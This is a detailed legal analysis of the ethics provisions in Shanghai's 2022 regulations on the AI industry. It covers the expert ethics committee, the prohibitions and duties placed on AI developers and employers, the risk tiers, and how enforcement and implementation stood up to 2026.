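# Ethics provisions of Shanghai's 2022 regulations on the AI industry

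## What the Regulations are and where ethics appears in them

The *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* ("the Regulations") are a city law. The Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the permanent body of the city's legislature, adopted them on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. Their purpose is mainly economic. Article 1 sets the goal of a world-class cluster of AI companies, and most of the 72 articles deal with computing power, data, money, skilled staff and the use of AI in factories, hospitals and city offices. A short chapter on governance near the end provides for an expert committee on AI ethics, prohibits certain uses of AI and sets duties for those who develop and deploy it.

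### Legal rank

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress, allows provinces and many cities to make their own laws, called local regulations (地方性法规). These are binding within the province or city but rank below the Constitution, national statutes and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's central government.

Shanghai has this power because it is one of four cities with the rank of a province. Article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of Local People's Congresses and Local People's Governments* (2022) grants it to the congresses of provinces, autonomous regions and "municipalities directly under the Central Government". The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the limits on this power. It divides lawmaking authority among state bodies, regulates their procedures and ranks the norms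 they produce, as NPC Observer, a website that follows the national legislature, explains in *NPC 2023* (2023). Shanghai legislated under the 2015 version, but the 2023 amendments left the basic limits in place.

Within those limits, a legislature of Shanghai's rank may specify how a national law applies locally and regulate local affairs. It may also legislate in a field where the state has no law yet, which was roughly the position with AI in 2022, when China had no national statute on AI as such. If a national law follows, any local provision that contradicts it loses its force, and the local legislature must amend or repeal it. Some subjects are closed to cities altogether, so Shanghai cannot create a crime, authorise detention or introduce a new tax.

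Under national law, Shanghai's legislators could have attached fines to many of the duties they wrote for AI companies. The current version of the law on administrative penalties, which are sanctions that government agencies impose without a criminal trial, took effect on 15 July 2021, according to NPC Observer's page on the *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalties* (2021) lets local regulations create any administrative penalty except restricting a person's freedom and revoking a business licence. Where a national law already punishes an act, the city must stay within the range that law sets. Where a national law regulates an act but attaches no penalty, the city may now add one. Liu, in *On The Boundary of Setting Administrative Punishment By Local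 Regulations*, regards this last power as a substantial expansion of what local legislatures can do.

Soft law, by contrast, consists of norms that a ministry, committee or industry body publishes to guide conduct, with no legal penalty of their own. The 2021 Ethical Norms, a national document on AI, are an example. An agency cannot fine a company merely for departing from such a document, because a penalty needs a basis in a law, a regulation or a formal government rule. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Administrative Penalty Law of the People's Republic of China* (1996) made a penalty without a legal basis void, and the 2021 revision kept that principle.

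The Regulations are binding law, but the ethical guidelines that the new expert committee is to draft would be soft law. However, Article 69 requires employers who use AI in hiring or managing staff to comply with "ethical norms" as well as laws. A binding article can thus give some legal weight to norms that have none by themselves, though the legislature did not specify which norms it meant.

### How the text was made

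Shanghai announced its plan for an AI law in February 2022. Shanghai Daily, in *上海发布2022年立法计划* (2022) ("Shanghai publishes its 2022 legislation plan"), reported that the municipal Justice Bureau had put the AI industry on that year's legislative list, along with preschool education and employment. AI was already one of three leading industries in the city's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

A week later, the newspaper Wenhui Bao published an essay by Ding (2022) on how Shanghai should build up its AI industry, *人工智能"上海高地"如何筑就* ("How to build the 'Shanghai highland' of AI"). Ding argued that the industry needed a balance between innovation and risk prevention that all parts of society could accept. Ding worried about both misuse of the technology and excessive caution that would slow the industry, and proposed a governance mechanism that would include companies, researchers and the public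 alongside the government. Ding was not speaking for the legislature, but Article 64 of the adopted text also aims for both development and security.

The draft came out around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a large annual event that Shanghai hosted on 1–3 September. The regulatory news service MLex reported on 2 September that the legislature had released the draft and would take comments until 13 September (*China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry*, 2022). According to MLex, the draft already included an AI ethics committee, stronger ethics rules for developers and a plan to explore a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply.

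One consultation meeting left a public trace. On 8 September officials and company representatives met in Yangpu district, at a centre that housed nearly 40 AI and big-data companies. The subdistrict around it serves as a grassroots contact point on legislation for both the city's legislature and its government. A commentary in Xinmin Evening News (2022) described what the companies wanted:

- The draft supported fast-track review for AI patents. Companies asked for the fast track to cover every patent that serves the AI industry, including patents on technologies that are not AI themselves.
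- They also asked for a clause in support of private enterprises, so that business parks could offer their tenants subsidies and tax rebates.

Neither request concerned ethics. The commentator did find that companies and officials agreed that governance needs to advance together with development, and gave data protection as the example because it matters to users' privacy and is also a problem for companies. This is a journalist's impression of their views, and the commentary contains no specific proposal on the ethics articles.

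The adopted text gave the companies at most part of what they asked for. Article 35 supports fast-track review for "relevant" patent applications in the AI field. That wording is slightly looser than the draft wording the newspaper quoted, though the change may have had nothing to do with the meeting. The final text never uses the term for private enterprises (民营企业), but Article 30 does encourage AI business parks to offer rent reductions.

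The Standing Committee adopted the Regulations nine days after the comment period closed, and they took effect nine days after that. *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (Xinhua, 2022) called them China's first provincial-level regulation on the AI sector. The qualifier "provincial-level" matters because Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province, had already passed its own AI law on 30 August, though it took effect on 1 November, after Shanghai's (Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例*, 2022).

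The fullest press account of the legislature's reasons came from Yan Rui, director of legal affairs in the Standing Committee. *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (Wang 2022) quoted Yan as saying that the law "places emphasis on industry innovation and guidance for future development" and would support the city's digital transformation. Yan gave no separate reason for the ethics articles, and Xinhua mentioned the ethics committee only as one item among the contents. The drafters' reasons for choosing a committee and for giving it its particular tasks can only be inferred from the text.

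### Where ethics sits in the structure

The Regulations have six chapters of very unequal length.

| Chapter | Articles | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–12 | Aims, definitions, departments, public outreach |
| II. Basic elements and innovation | 13–26 | Computing power, algorithms, data, research |
| III. Development of the sector | 27–45 | Funding, staff, patents, standards, chips, robots, vehicles, medical devices |
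| IV. Enabling application | 46–63 | AI in business, daily life and city administration |
| V. Governance and security | 64–70 | Supervision, ethics committee, prohibitions, specific duties |
| VI. Supplementary provisions | 71–72 | List of technologies, start date |

Chapters II to IV contain 51 of the 72 articles, and Chapter V contains seven. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reflected this emphasis when it translated the Regulations into English. Its introduction to the *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) summarised the law's aims as gathering computing infrastructure, data centres, financing and talent for the industry, and applying AI in municipal governance. The summary does not mention ethics, whereas CSET's introduction to the *Regulations for the Promotion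 of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* highlighted that law's emphasis on ethical guidelines against discrimination and invasion of privacy.

The Chinese word for ethics (伦理) appears in only four articles of Shanghai's regulations. Three are in Chapter V: Article 66 on the expert committee, Article 67 on those who develop and apply AI, and Article 69 on employers. The fourth is Article 12, on public education, under which the city is to publicise progress in AI through the media and strengthen guidance on "ethical safety" and social values. CSET translated this phrase as "ethics, security", treating it as two ideas. Article 66 also uses the phrase, for the systems that companies should explore, and there it reads more naturally as one idea, the prevention of ethical harm.

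Article 4 belongs with these four although it doesn't use the word "ethics". It lists four principles for the industry's development: putting people first, using science and technology for good, relying on innovation and letting the market lead. The first two are ethical in substance, but they are listed with two economic principles, and the article doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

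### Which departments hold which powers

Under Article 6 the municipal department of economy and informatization, the city's industry ministry in effect, is the lead department for AI. It plans, coordinates and promotes the sector. The development and reform department handles major projects and infrastructure. Three other departments have work that comes closer to ethics:

- The science and technology department funds and supports research, and its duties include advancing the "governance of AI technologies".
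- The cyberspace department coordinates network security and supervises online content.
- The market regulation department looks after standards, testing, certification and product quality.

Departments for education, health, employment, national security and several other fields make policy for AI within their existing remits.

Article 6 does not assign ethics by name to any department. The nearest phrase is "governance", a task of the science department that the legislature left undefined. The lead role went to the department responsible for growing the industry. Article 64 requires "relevant departments" to inspect and supervise the use of AI "in accordance with the law", but that phrase refers to powers the departments hold under other legislation.

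### No chapter on legal liability

The AI Regulations have no "Legal Liability" chapter, which many Chinese regulatory laws use to set penalties for breaching the duties in earlier chapters. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress also left this chapter out of its AI law. Shanghai does include such chapters in other legislation, such as the regulations on law enforcement in urban management that Shanghai Municipality (2021) adopted a year before the AI Regulations.

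The prohibitions in Chapter V are legally binding, but the city set no penalty of its own for violating them. An agency that wants to fine a company for a violation has to find the penalty in another law, such as the national law on personal information.

The Regulations mention administrative penalties only once, in Article 65, which allows departments to draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish. Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer whom Wang interviewed, defended this leniency by arguing that research is a process of constantly making mistakes. His argument is fair for laboratory work but weaker for products already in use, and the clause covers violations "in the AI development" generally, without distinguishing between them.

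### How to read "shall", "encourage" and "explore"

How much an article requires depends largely on its verb, and the verbs are best checked in the Chinese text, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022).

"Shall" (应当) marks a duty, as in Article 64, under which the relevant departments shall carry out safety inspections of AI applications. "Shall not" (不得) is the strongest wording in the Regulations and occurs in Article 67, on prohibited acts, and Article 69, on discrimination by employers.

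Under Article 16, the city encourages (鼓励) those responsible for algorithm models that affect the public interest to submit evaluation reports to the authorities and to explain in plain terms how the algorithm works. This creates no duty for them, so a company that submits nothing breaks no rule. The official English version uses the phrase "shall be encouraged", which a hasty reader could mistake for an obligation.

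"Explore" (探索) commits an authority only to look into something. Under Article 9, the economy and informatization department is to explore a "negative list" of AI research and applications that are off limits. The article sets no deadline, and the department would still comply if it studied the idea and dropped it.

The English versions blur these grades because they often use "shall" where the Chinese has a bare verb. In Article 12, the Chinese reads that the city "strengthens" ethical guidance, while both the official translation and CSET's have "shall". Article 4 does contain 应当 in the Chinese, which CSET translated as "should". In Article 66, the official English reads "This Municipality shall set up an expert committee on AI ethics", but the Chinese again has a bare verb, "this city sets up". This wording in a Chinese law still commits the city to act, but the article sets no deadline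 for creating the committee.

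## The expert committee on AI ethics and its guidelines

Article 66 gives the expert committee on AI ethics six tasks, from organising guidelines to educating the public. The committee covers the whole city, whereas the ethics review committees inside universities, hospitals and companies examine individual research projects under national rules.

### The six tasks

The committee's first task is to organise the drafting of ethical guidelines for AI. The Chinese text that the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted uses the verb "organise" (组织制定), so the committee could leave the writing to a university or an industry association. The official English version, "taking lead in formulating", suggests a more active role. No article obliges companies to follow the guidelines. Article 67 requires developers to strengthen their ethical awareness but doesn't mention the committee. The employers'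 rule in Article 69 comes closest to doing so, because it uses the same term for "ethical norms" (伦理规范) that Article 66 uses for the subject of the guidelines. A court interpreting Article 69 could reasonably consult a guideline from the committee, though it would not have to.

The committee is also to guide universities, research institutes, companies and industry associations in research on AI ethics, and to encourage them to take part in debates and the setting of norms in China and abroad. This could lead to joint studies or to proposals for national and international standards. The institutions have no duty to accept the guidance, and the committee controls no research money that might persuade them, since Article 24 puts the science and technology department in charge of setting up the city's AI research programme.

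The committee's role towards companies is even weaker. It "promotes" (推动) their efforts to "explore" (探索) internal systems for ethics and safety, so a company without such a system breaks no rule. A report that SenseTime (商汤科技, 2022), a large Chinese AI software company, published in November 2022 suggests what such a system might include, with chapters on the company's ethics organisation, joint research, governance practice and cooperation with others. The Regulations had been in force for less than two months, so SenseTime had probably started this work without prompting from the committee.

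Risk assessment is the committee's task closest to regulation. The committee is to assess the potential risks of AI applications in key areas such as health and public safety, which could mean a report on a single product or on a whole field. Companies have no duty to give the committee data or access, and the legislature named no recipient for the results. An assessment could help officials decide which products belong on the high-risk list in Article 65, but that article doesn't mention the committee. Another difficulty is that some assessments would concern systems the city itself runs, since the city is to expand its own use of AI in public safety, traffic and emergency response under Article 62.

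The committee's fifth task is to offer consultation on AI ethics in general and to advise government departments on their decisions. The departments do not have to ask for its advice, follow it, or explain why if they decide against it.

Finally, the committee is to carry out education and publicity on ethical safety. This could take the form of printed material or voluntary courses and talks. The work overlaps with the city's duty under Article 12 to guide the public on the same subject.

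### What the article leaves open

The regulations are less specific about the ethics committee than about the strategy advisory committee. Under Article 7 of the English version published by the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the municipal government sets up the advisory committee with experts from universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations. Under Article 66, "this Municipality" sets up the ethics committee, and the word "expert" in the committee's name is the only indication of who its members should be.

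The article does not specify who appoints the members, how many there are or how long they serve. It contains no rule on conflicts of interest, so people from AI companies could sit on the committee and help write guidelines for their own industry. It does not provide for a budget, a secretariat or a voting procedure, and it neither sets a deadline for the guidelines nor requires their publication. The committee has no power to stop a project, demand documents or punish a company.

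The committee's independence would depend a good deal on which department hosts it. The obvious candidate, the economy and informatization department, also promotes the industry. The science and technology department could also host it.

Departments can settle such details later in working rules. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Planning and Natural Resources did so for an expert committee on urban renewal in its *上海市城市更新专家委员会工作规程（试行）* (2023) ("Trial working rules of the Shanghai urban renewal expert committee"). Under these rules, the bureau draws up the list of members with other departments, appoints them for five years and runs the committee's daily business. Similar rules would give the AI ethics committee a clear structure but also make it dependent on whichever department picked its members.

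### How Shenzhen's committee differs

Shenzhen's AI law also provides for an ethics committee. Article 65 of that law, in CSET's translation, gives it a more supervisory role.

| | Shanghai, Article 66 | Shenzhen, Article 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | "This Municipality" | Municipal government |
| Norms | Organises the drafting of ethical guidelines | Researches ethical and security norms and builds a system for managing them |
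| Companies | Encourages them to explore internal systems | Publishes guidelines, white papers and model cases; assesses and supervises how companies apply the norms |
| Risks | Assesses AI applications in health, public safety and other key areas | Analyses effects of data and algorithms on information rights, social ethics and employment |
| Advice to departments | Included | Not among the listed tasks |
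| Public education | Included | Left to the city and its departments (Article 61) |
| Daily work | No provision | Municipal industry department |

The main difference is that Shenzhen's committee is tasked with checking whether companies apply ethical norms, while Shanghai's is not. An official commentary on the Shenzhen law described the committee as a dedicated governance institution that was expected to strengthen "overall planning, regulation, guidance, and coordination" of AI ethics.

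Shenzhen's other articles also give ethical norms more force. Article 69 requires AI companies to include compliance with the norms in their professional codes and to train their staff in ethical risks. Under Article 70, the city encourages people to report violations of the norms to the industry department. Article 72 requires anyone engaged in AI research or application to follow the norms and to assess the possible harm from their products. The last item in that article's list of prohibited acts covers conduct that violates "ethical and security norms".

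A norm from Shenzhen's committee could thus become binding on companies in the city, although the legislators didn't specify that "norms" means the committee's own. Any punishment would still have to be based on the Civil Code or another law. The Shenzhen committee cannot stop a project either, and Article 65 has no rules on the number of members, their terms or their independence. The industry department handles the committee's daily work, so it is clear which part of the government hosts the committee, but that department has an interest in the success of the companies it supervises.

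Shanghai's text is stronger in one respect. It expressly directs the committee to work on health and public safety, where a faulty system can injure people, and also to advise government departments.

### Shanghai's other expert bodies

Several Shanghai committees have similar names or tasks, and their work is easy to attribute to the wrong one.

Article 7 gave a legal basis to an existing strategy advisory committee, which advises on the development of the industry. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022) describes a meeting on 26 February 2022, seven months before the law passed. Vice Mayor Zhang Wei praised the members' contributions and called for progress on local AI legislation. Wu Jincheng, who chaired the Commission, put better governance first among three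 priorities for the next stage.

Shanghai founded the expert committee on AI industry security on 2 July 2019. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019), the city built it on the strategy advisory committee. Its director, the computer scientist He Jifeng, and its deputy director, Jiang Changjun, both attended the strategy committee's 2022 meeting as members. The security committee's secretariat was at a cybersecurity research institute. On the day it was founded, the committee issued an initiative with eight goals, including privacy protection, fair algorithms and transparent supervision. Much of this concerns ethics, but the initiative cannot be an Article 66 guideline because it came out three years before the Regulations.

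In 2025 Shanghai formed its first general committee on science and technology ethics. The *上海科技进步报告* ("Report on Shanghai's scientific and technological progress") for that year, by the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (上海市科委), notes in a brief entry that the city also made working rules for the committee and held its first meeting. Questions about AI would presumably fall within the committee's field, so it might take over some of the work that Article 66 assigns to the AI ethics committee, but the entry mentions no link between the two.

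Most recently, researchers and institutions founded a national academic society for science and technology ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026. The society plans to work on ethical norms and standards, give professional advice and promote education, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). These tasks resemble those in Article 66, but the society is a voluntary national association and has no role under Shanghai's law.

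### The public record since 2022

Chinese-language web and news searches found no founding notice, membership list, meeting report or guideline from the AI ethics committee as of December 2026. The committee could exist without any of these being public, since the Regulations don't require it to publish anything and its advice to government departments may well stay internal.

The silence is still a little surprising, because the department that leads on AI has publicised other expert bodies. When it set up an expert committee on data trading, it published *第一届上海市数据交易专家委员会专家名单* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2021), a list of all 31 members, with a notice that named the chair and five deputy chairs and invited organisations to request advice. After the Regulations took effect, *Shanghai Future Industry Brain-Computer Interface Expert Committee was established*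 (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2023) announced that committee's inaugural meeting. However, these examples are of little relevance if another department hosts the AI ethics committee.

Some documents from 2026 might have been expected to mention the committee or its guidelines:

- ShanghaiTech University's *科技伦理相关规范和准则* (2026), a list of norms on research ethics, has four documents in its AI section. They include the 2021 Ethical Norms and the 2026 Review Measures, but no guideline from Shanghai. The university may simply have preferred national documents.
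- 看看新闻Knews' *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), a news report on Shanghai's approach to AI governance, described a system that combines policy, technology and ethics. Its examples were the Regulations' treatment of high-risk AI and a centre that helps companies with compliance. The committee does not appear.
- The city's Communist Party committee passed a resolution on 24 July 2026 that covered AI governance. The text, which Yicai published as *十二届上海市委九次全会决议* (2026), calls for better evaluation systems, stronger safety supervision and participation in global governance, with no reference to the ethics committee.

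A month after the resolution, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, set out similar priorities. Yicai's *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地！* (2026) reports that he called for research on key safety technologies, a tiered system of regulation and faster work on evaluation standards. Officials and journalists often leave minor bodies out of such texts, so these omissions don't prove that the committee is inactive, but they do suggest that it is not prominent in the city's AI policy.

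Yicai's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026) reported the release of an international action plan on AI ethics at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The national Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other bodies guided its release, so it is not a guideline of the municipal committee.

### Advice and fast-changing technology

Critics could object that a committee that can only advise will change little. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, raised a related problem at the new national society's first conference. According to Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), Jiang thinks the field of science and technology ethics has enough consensus but too little action, because ethical principles lack concrete standards of measurement. If the committee only asked companies to be fair and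 careful, its guidelines would have the same weakness.

But Jiang also observed that technology is changing faster than rules, which is the best argument for such a committee. Experts can revise a guideline whenever a new type of system appears, whereas an amendment to the Regulations has to go through the legislature. The same concern is reflected in Article 65, under which the government should adapt its rules to the rapid development of AI.

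Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2024) covered a 2024 ethics forum in Shanghai where speakers discussed when to regulate AI. Matthew Liao, director of the Center for Bioethics at New York University, pointed out that early intervention can steer a technology, but that later risks are hard to predict at that stage. Soft guidance suits this stage fairly well, because a mistaken guideline is easier to withdraw than a mistaken ban. Gao Wen, head of the AI subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee, thought it practical to design a switch into AI now, just as carmakers fit brakes while building a car. Shanghai's committee could recommend but not require such a switch.

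The need for flexibility is a good reason to keep the guidelines non-binding, but a weaker reason to let departments ignore the committee's risk assessments. Departments may disregard a warning about a medical system, for example, without giving any reason. Jiang favours letting the market, society and citizens share in governance while the government controls the most serious matters. Under that arrangement, an expert committee would not need the power to ban anything, but it would need a reliable way to reach the officials who have that power. The legislature could have required departments to consult the committee before deciding which products are high-risk, or to answer its assessments in writing, and neither duty would have made the guidelines harder to revise.

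## Duties on those who develop, supply and use AI

The expert committee can only advise, so any binding duties on companies must come from the other articles of Chapter V. Article 67 applies to AI in general, and Articles 68 to 70 cover biometric services, employers and public services. Article 65 sorts AI products by risk.

### Whom Article 67 covers

Article 67 applies to "relevant entities" (相关主体) that research, develop or apply AI. The Regulations don't define the term. In Chinese law 主体 can mean any legal subject, so it could include a company, a university, a government agency or a private person. Under Article 3, the activity must take place in Shanghai. A company based elsewhere that sells to users in the city would plausibly meet that condition, but the text is unclear on this.

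The first three prohibitions apply to those who "provide" products or services, which in practice means suppliers. The other three apply to conduct of any kind, so they could cover an individual who uses a face-swapping app to make a fake video of a neighbour. Otherwise, these articles treat individuals mainly as people to protect: users and consumers in Article 67, workers in Article 69, and elderly people, disabled people, women and minors in Article 70. An ordinary user has no duty to learn how a system works or to report its faults, whereas the 2021 Ethical Norms address users directly.

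### "Ethical awareness" and "ethical standards"

Article 67 sets two general duties before it lists the prohibitions. In the Chinese text, entities must obey laws and regulations and "strengthen ethical awareness" (增强伦理意识). In the English version from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the second duty is to "observe ethical standards".

The English wording implies a set of standards that a company can breach. If the ethics committee published a guideline on chatbots for children, for example, a reader of the English version could conclude that Article 67 made it compulsory. The Chinese wording concerns a company's attitude, and a company could probably satisfy it with a staff training course. The word "shall" still makes this a duty, but an official would struggle to prove that a company had failed to become more aware.

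CSET's translation seems closer to the Chinese. The English text of *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, matches CSET's in the first twelve articles. AGORA's version of Article 67 reads "enhance their ethical awareness".

The drafters probably chose the weaker phrase on purpose, since two articles later they required employers, and only employers, to "comply with" (符合) ethical norms.

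### The six prohibitions and the national laws behind them

Any penalty for a breach of Article 67 must come from national law. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, notes that China has separate rules for applications such as recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, rather than a single AI statute. Deep synthesis (深度合成) is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. General statutes on data, consumers and competition cover much of what the application-specific rules do not.

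| Prohibited in Article 67 | Main national laws | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Products or services that endanger national or public security | Criminal Law, Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law | Criminal punishment; fines of up to 10 million yuan for harming national security by breaking the rules on "core" state data |
| 2. Products or services that endanger users' safety or property, or infringe their privacy or personal information rights | Product Quality Law, Consumer Rights Protection Law, Personal Information Protection Law | Fines and damages; in serious data cases, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
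| 3. Products or services that discriminate by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief | No general statute; Personal Information Protection Law for automated decisions, 2023 interim measures for generative AI | Orders to correct or suspend a service; fines where a data law applies |
| 4. Algorithmic price discrimination, consumer fraud, monopoly or unfair competition | Personal Information Protection Law, Consumer Rights Protection Law, Anti-Monopoly Law, Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Triple damages for fraud; 1–10% of annual sales for abuse of a dominant position |
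| 5. Deep synthesis that the state prohibits | National deep synthesis provisions of 2023 | Penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law |
| 6. Other breaches of law, public order or good morals | Whichever law the conduct breaches; Civil Code | As that law provides; a contract against public order is void |

National law matches Shanghai's provisions least closely on discrimination. The interim measures require providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design their models, but they don't cover systems that generate no content, such as older scoring systems. The Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions about individuals to be fair, but it doesn't list protected characteristics. Shanghai's list therefore adds to national law, though violating it carries no fine.

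The Price Law forbids a seller to discriminate on price between other businesses that trade on equal terms, but this does not help a shopper whom an app charges more than other customers. The shopper has to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, which forbids unreasonable differences in price through automated decisions. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports that the national legislature planned to revise the Price Law in 2026.

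The fifth prohibition covers whatever the state prohibits at the time. The national provisions on deep synthesis therefore extended it without any action by the city when they took effect on 10 January 2023, three months after the Regulations. Arnold & Porter's *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) describes the deep synthesis provisions as rules for generative AI and contrasts them with the broader, earlier provisions on recommendation algorithms, which also cover systems that rank, filter or search information.

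The sixth prohibition is a catch-all. A vague standard such as "good morals" is a poor basis for a fine, and the Civil Code uses it mainly to decide whether a contract or other private act is valid. A breach of Article 67 alone would not void a contract, because the Civil Code's rule on illegal contracts covers national laws and State Council regulations but not local regulations.

### Enforcement in Shanghai

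City agencies act against the misuse of AI, mostly as part of national campaigns. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (June 2025) reported on one that targeted six types of violation, including apps that "undress" people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. Since late April, the campaign had led to the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, and to penalties against more than 1,400 accounts. Platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili also opened channels for users to report harmful AI content.

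That November the city's internet regulator told app stores to remove 54 apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that between 13 May and 26 June the next year, the regulator directed 17 major platforms to review their own services, remove or block more than 4.87 million pieces of content and close over 18,000 accounts.

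Much of this conduct would also breach Article 67, especially its bans on privacy violations and unlawful deep synthesis. But the instructions came from Beijing, and the regulator could have acted without the Regulations. The figures mostly count deleted content and closed accounts, so it is hard to tell from them how often the city fines companies. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to national requirements to label AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

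### Biometric services, employers and public services

Article 68 applies to services that identify people by their faces, fingerprints, voices or other bodily features. It covers both the company that runs the service and the one that provides technical support, so if a gym chain uses face recognition, the chain and its software supplier both have duties. Each must adopt "secure and controllable" technical safeguards and set up a system for managing its algorithms. The cyberspace department and other agencies are to supervise them.

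Article 68 does not cover consent, storage periods or deletion, which national law regulates. The Personal Information Protection Law classes biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent for its use. National measures on face recognition, in force since June 2025, also bar businesses from making a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. The national rules therefore help a customer who objects to a face scan more than Article 68 does.

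Article 69 covers employers that use AI to help with labour discipline, work scheduling, hiring and promotion. They must comply with the law and ethical norms, must not set discriminatory conditions and must protect workers' lawful rights. The article does not list pay, and it would cover dismissal only as a form of discipline. The Chinese term for employer (用人单位) normally implies an employment relationship, so a delivery platform could argue that the article does not cover its self-employed riders. The national provisions on recommendation algorithms partly fill that gap, because they require platforms that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect those workers' rights on pay, hours and the allocation of orders.

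Article 70 encourages the use of AI in education, medical care, elderly care, childcare and help for disabled people. Providers of "intelligent public services" must fully consider the needs of elderly people, disabled people, women and minors, and offer alternatives where necessary. For example, a hospital that moves its appointments to an AI assistant might keep a telephone line or a staffed desk. The legislature did not specify when alternatives are necessary. A national accessibility law, in force since September 2023, is stricter. It requires public service venues that handle matters such as health care, social security or bill payments to keep traditional options such as on-site guidance and service by staff.

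### Risk tiers without detailed rules

Under Article 65, high-risk AI products and services go on a list and undergo a compliance review, which is to follow the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability. For low- and medium-risk ones, the article prescribes disclosure beforehand and control afterwards, so that companies can try them out early.

This division is sensible, but the article does not explain how to apply it. It doesn't define high risk or specify who draws up the list, who carries out the review, or whether a product must pass before it goes on sale. For the lower tiers, it doesn't specify what a company must disclose or to whom. The legislature left these details to measures that the municipal government was to issue separately, and set no deadline for them.

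Searches found no such measures as of December 2026, though the city could have issued internal guidance. In July 2026 the news outlet 看看新闻Knews still described the two tiers in the 2022 wording and mentioned no list or review procedure. Without the measures, a company cannot tell which tier its product is in, and the review has no public procedure.

The city has been quicker to carry out the parts of the Regulations that promote AI. In 2023 the Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization published *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* ("Shanghai list of AI demonstration applications"), which lists uses of AI that the city wants to spread, beginning with large models in fields such as manufacturing, finance and medicine. The municipal government's implementation plan of December 2024 also cites the Regulations. Its goals for the end of 2025 included about 50 open industry datasets for training AI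 and three to five incubators for large-model companies.

### Voluntary algorithm reports and the negative list

Besides voluntary reports on algorithm models that affect the public interest, Article 16 encourages companies and third parties to test algorithm models in general. The economy and informatization department is to explore a filing system for models that have been tested, with a focus on data sets, algorithm design and training. Under Article 49, city departments are to explore ways to evaluate the overall social impact of AI products.

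These steps are voluntary or exploratory, but a company may have to make a compulsory filing under national law. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of those algorithms with the cyberspace authorities. The national filing covers a narrower set of systems than Article 16. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model could affect the public interest without influencing public opinion. The Shanghai report would be useful in that case if the hospital chose to submit one.

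Article 9 lets people and organisations innovate in AI except where national or city rules explicitly prohibit an activity. The economy and informatization department is to explore a negative list, which could gather those prohibitions in one place. It would differ from the high-risk list in Article 65, which would cover products that could still go ahead after a review. Searches found no negative list for AI either.

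### The list of unpunished minor violations

Article 65 prescribes criticism, guidance and formal talks for the minor violations that city departments may leave unpunished. AGORA's English text mistranslates the name of the list of these violations as a "list of non-administrative penalties". The Chinese refers to violations that receive no administrative penalty.

Weng Guanxing, the Shanghai lawyer whom Wang interviewed in 2022, argued that tolerance for small infractions would encourage researchers to explore the frontiers of science. Weng also said that allowing minor errors during research and development is an international convention.

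One objection to such a list is that it weakens deterrence, because a company that expects no fine for a first offence has less reason to test its product before launch. This matters more with AI than with most products because the harm is often hard to see. Shoppers rarely know that an algorithm has raised a price, and a company can report no harm when nobody has checked for any. One faulty model may also affect millions of people before anyone corrects it.

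The seriousness of the objection depends on the conditions for leniency, which national law already sets. Shanghai's civil affairs bureau quotes the rule, from the law on administrative penalties, in a notice on its own list. An agency must not punish a violation that was minor, caused no harm and was corrected in time. It may also spare a first-time offender who caused only slight harm and corrected the violation in time. A city department can specify how these conditions apply to AI, but it cannot use its list to excuse serious violations.

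Shanghai already had such lists. China Services Info's *Companies given pass on minor breaches* (2019) describes a first cross-industry list of 34 types of violation, such as misstated advertisements and faulty firefighting equipment. The Commission, the department that leads on AI, also has a list, in force from May 2023 to May 2028. Three of its seven items concern radio equipment, three concern controlled chemicals and one concerns excess electricity use. None concerns AI, and searches found no separate AI list.

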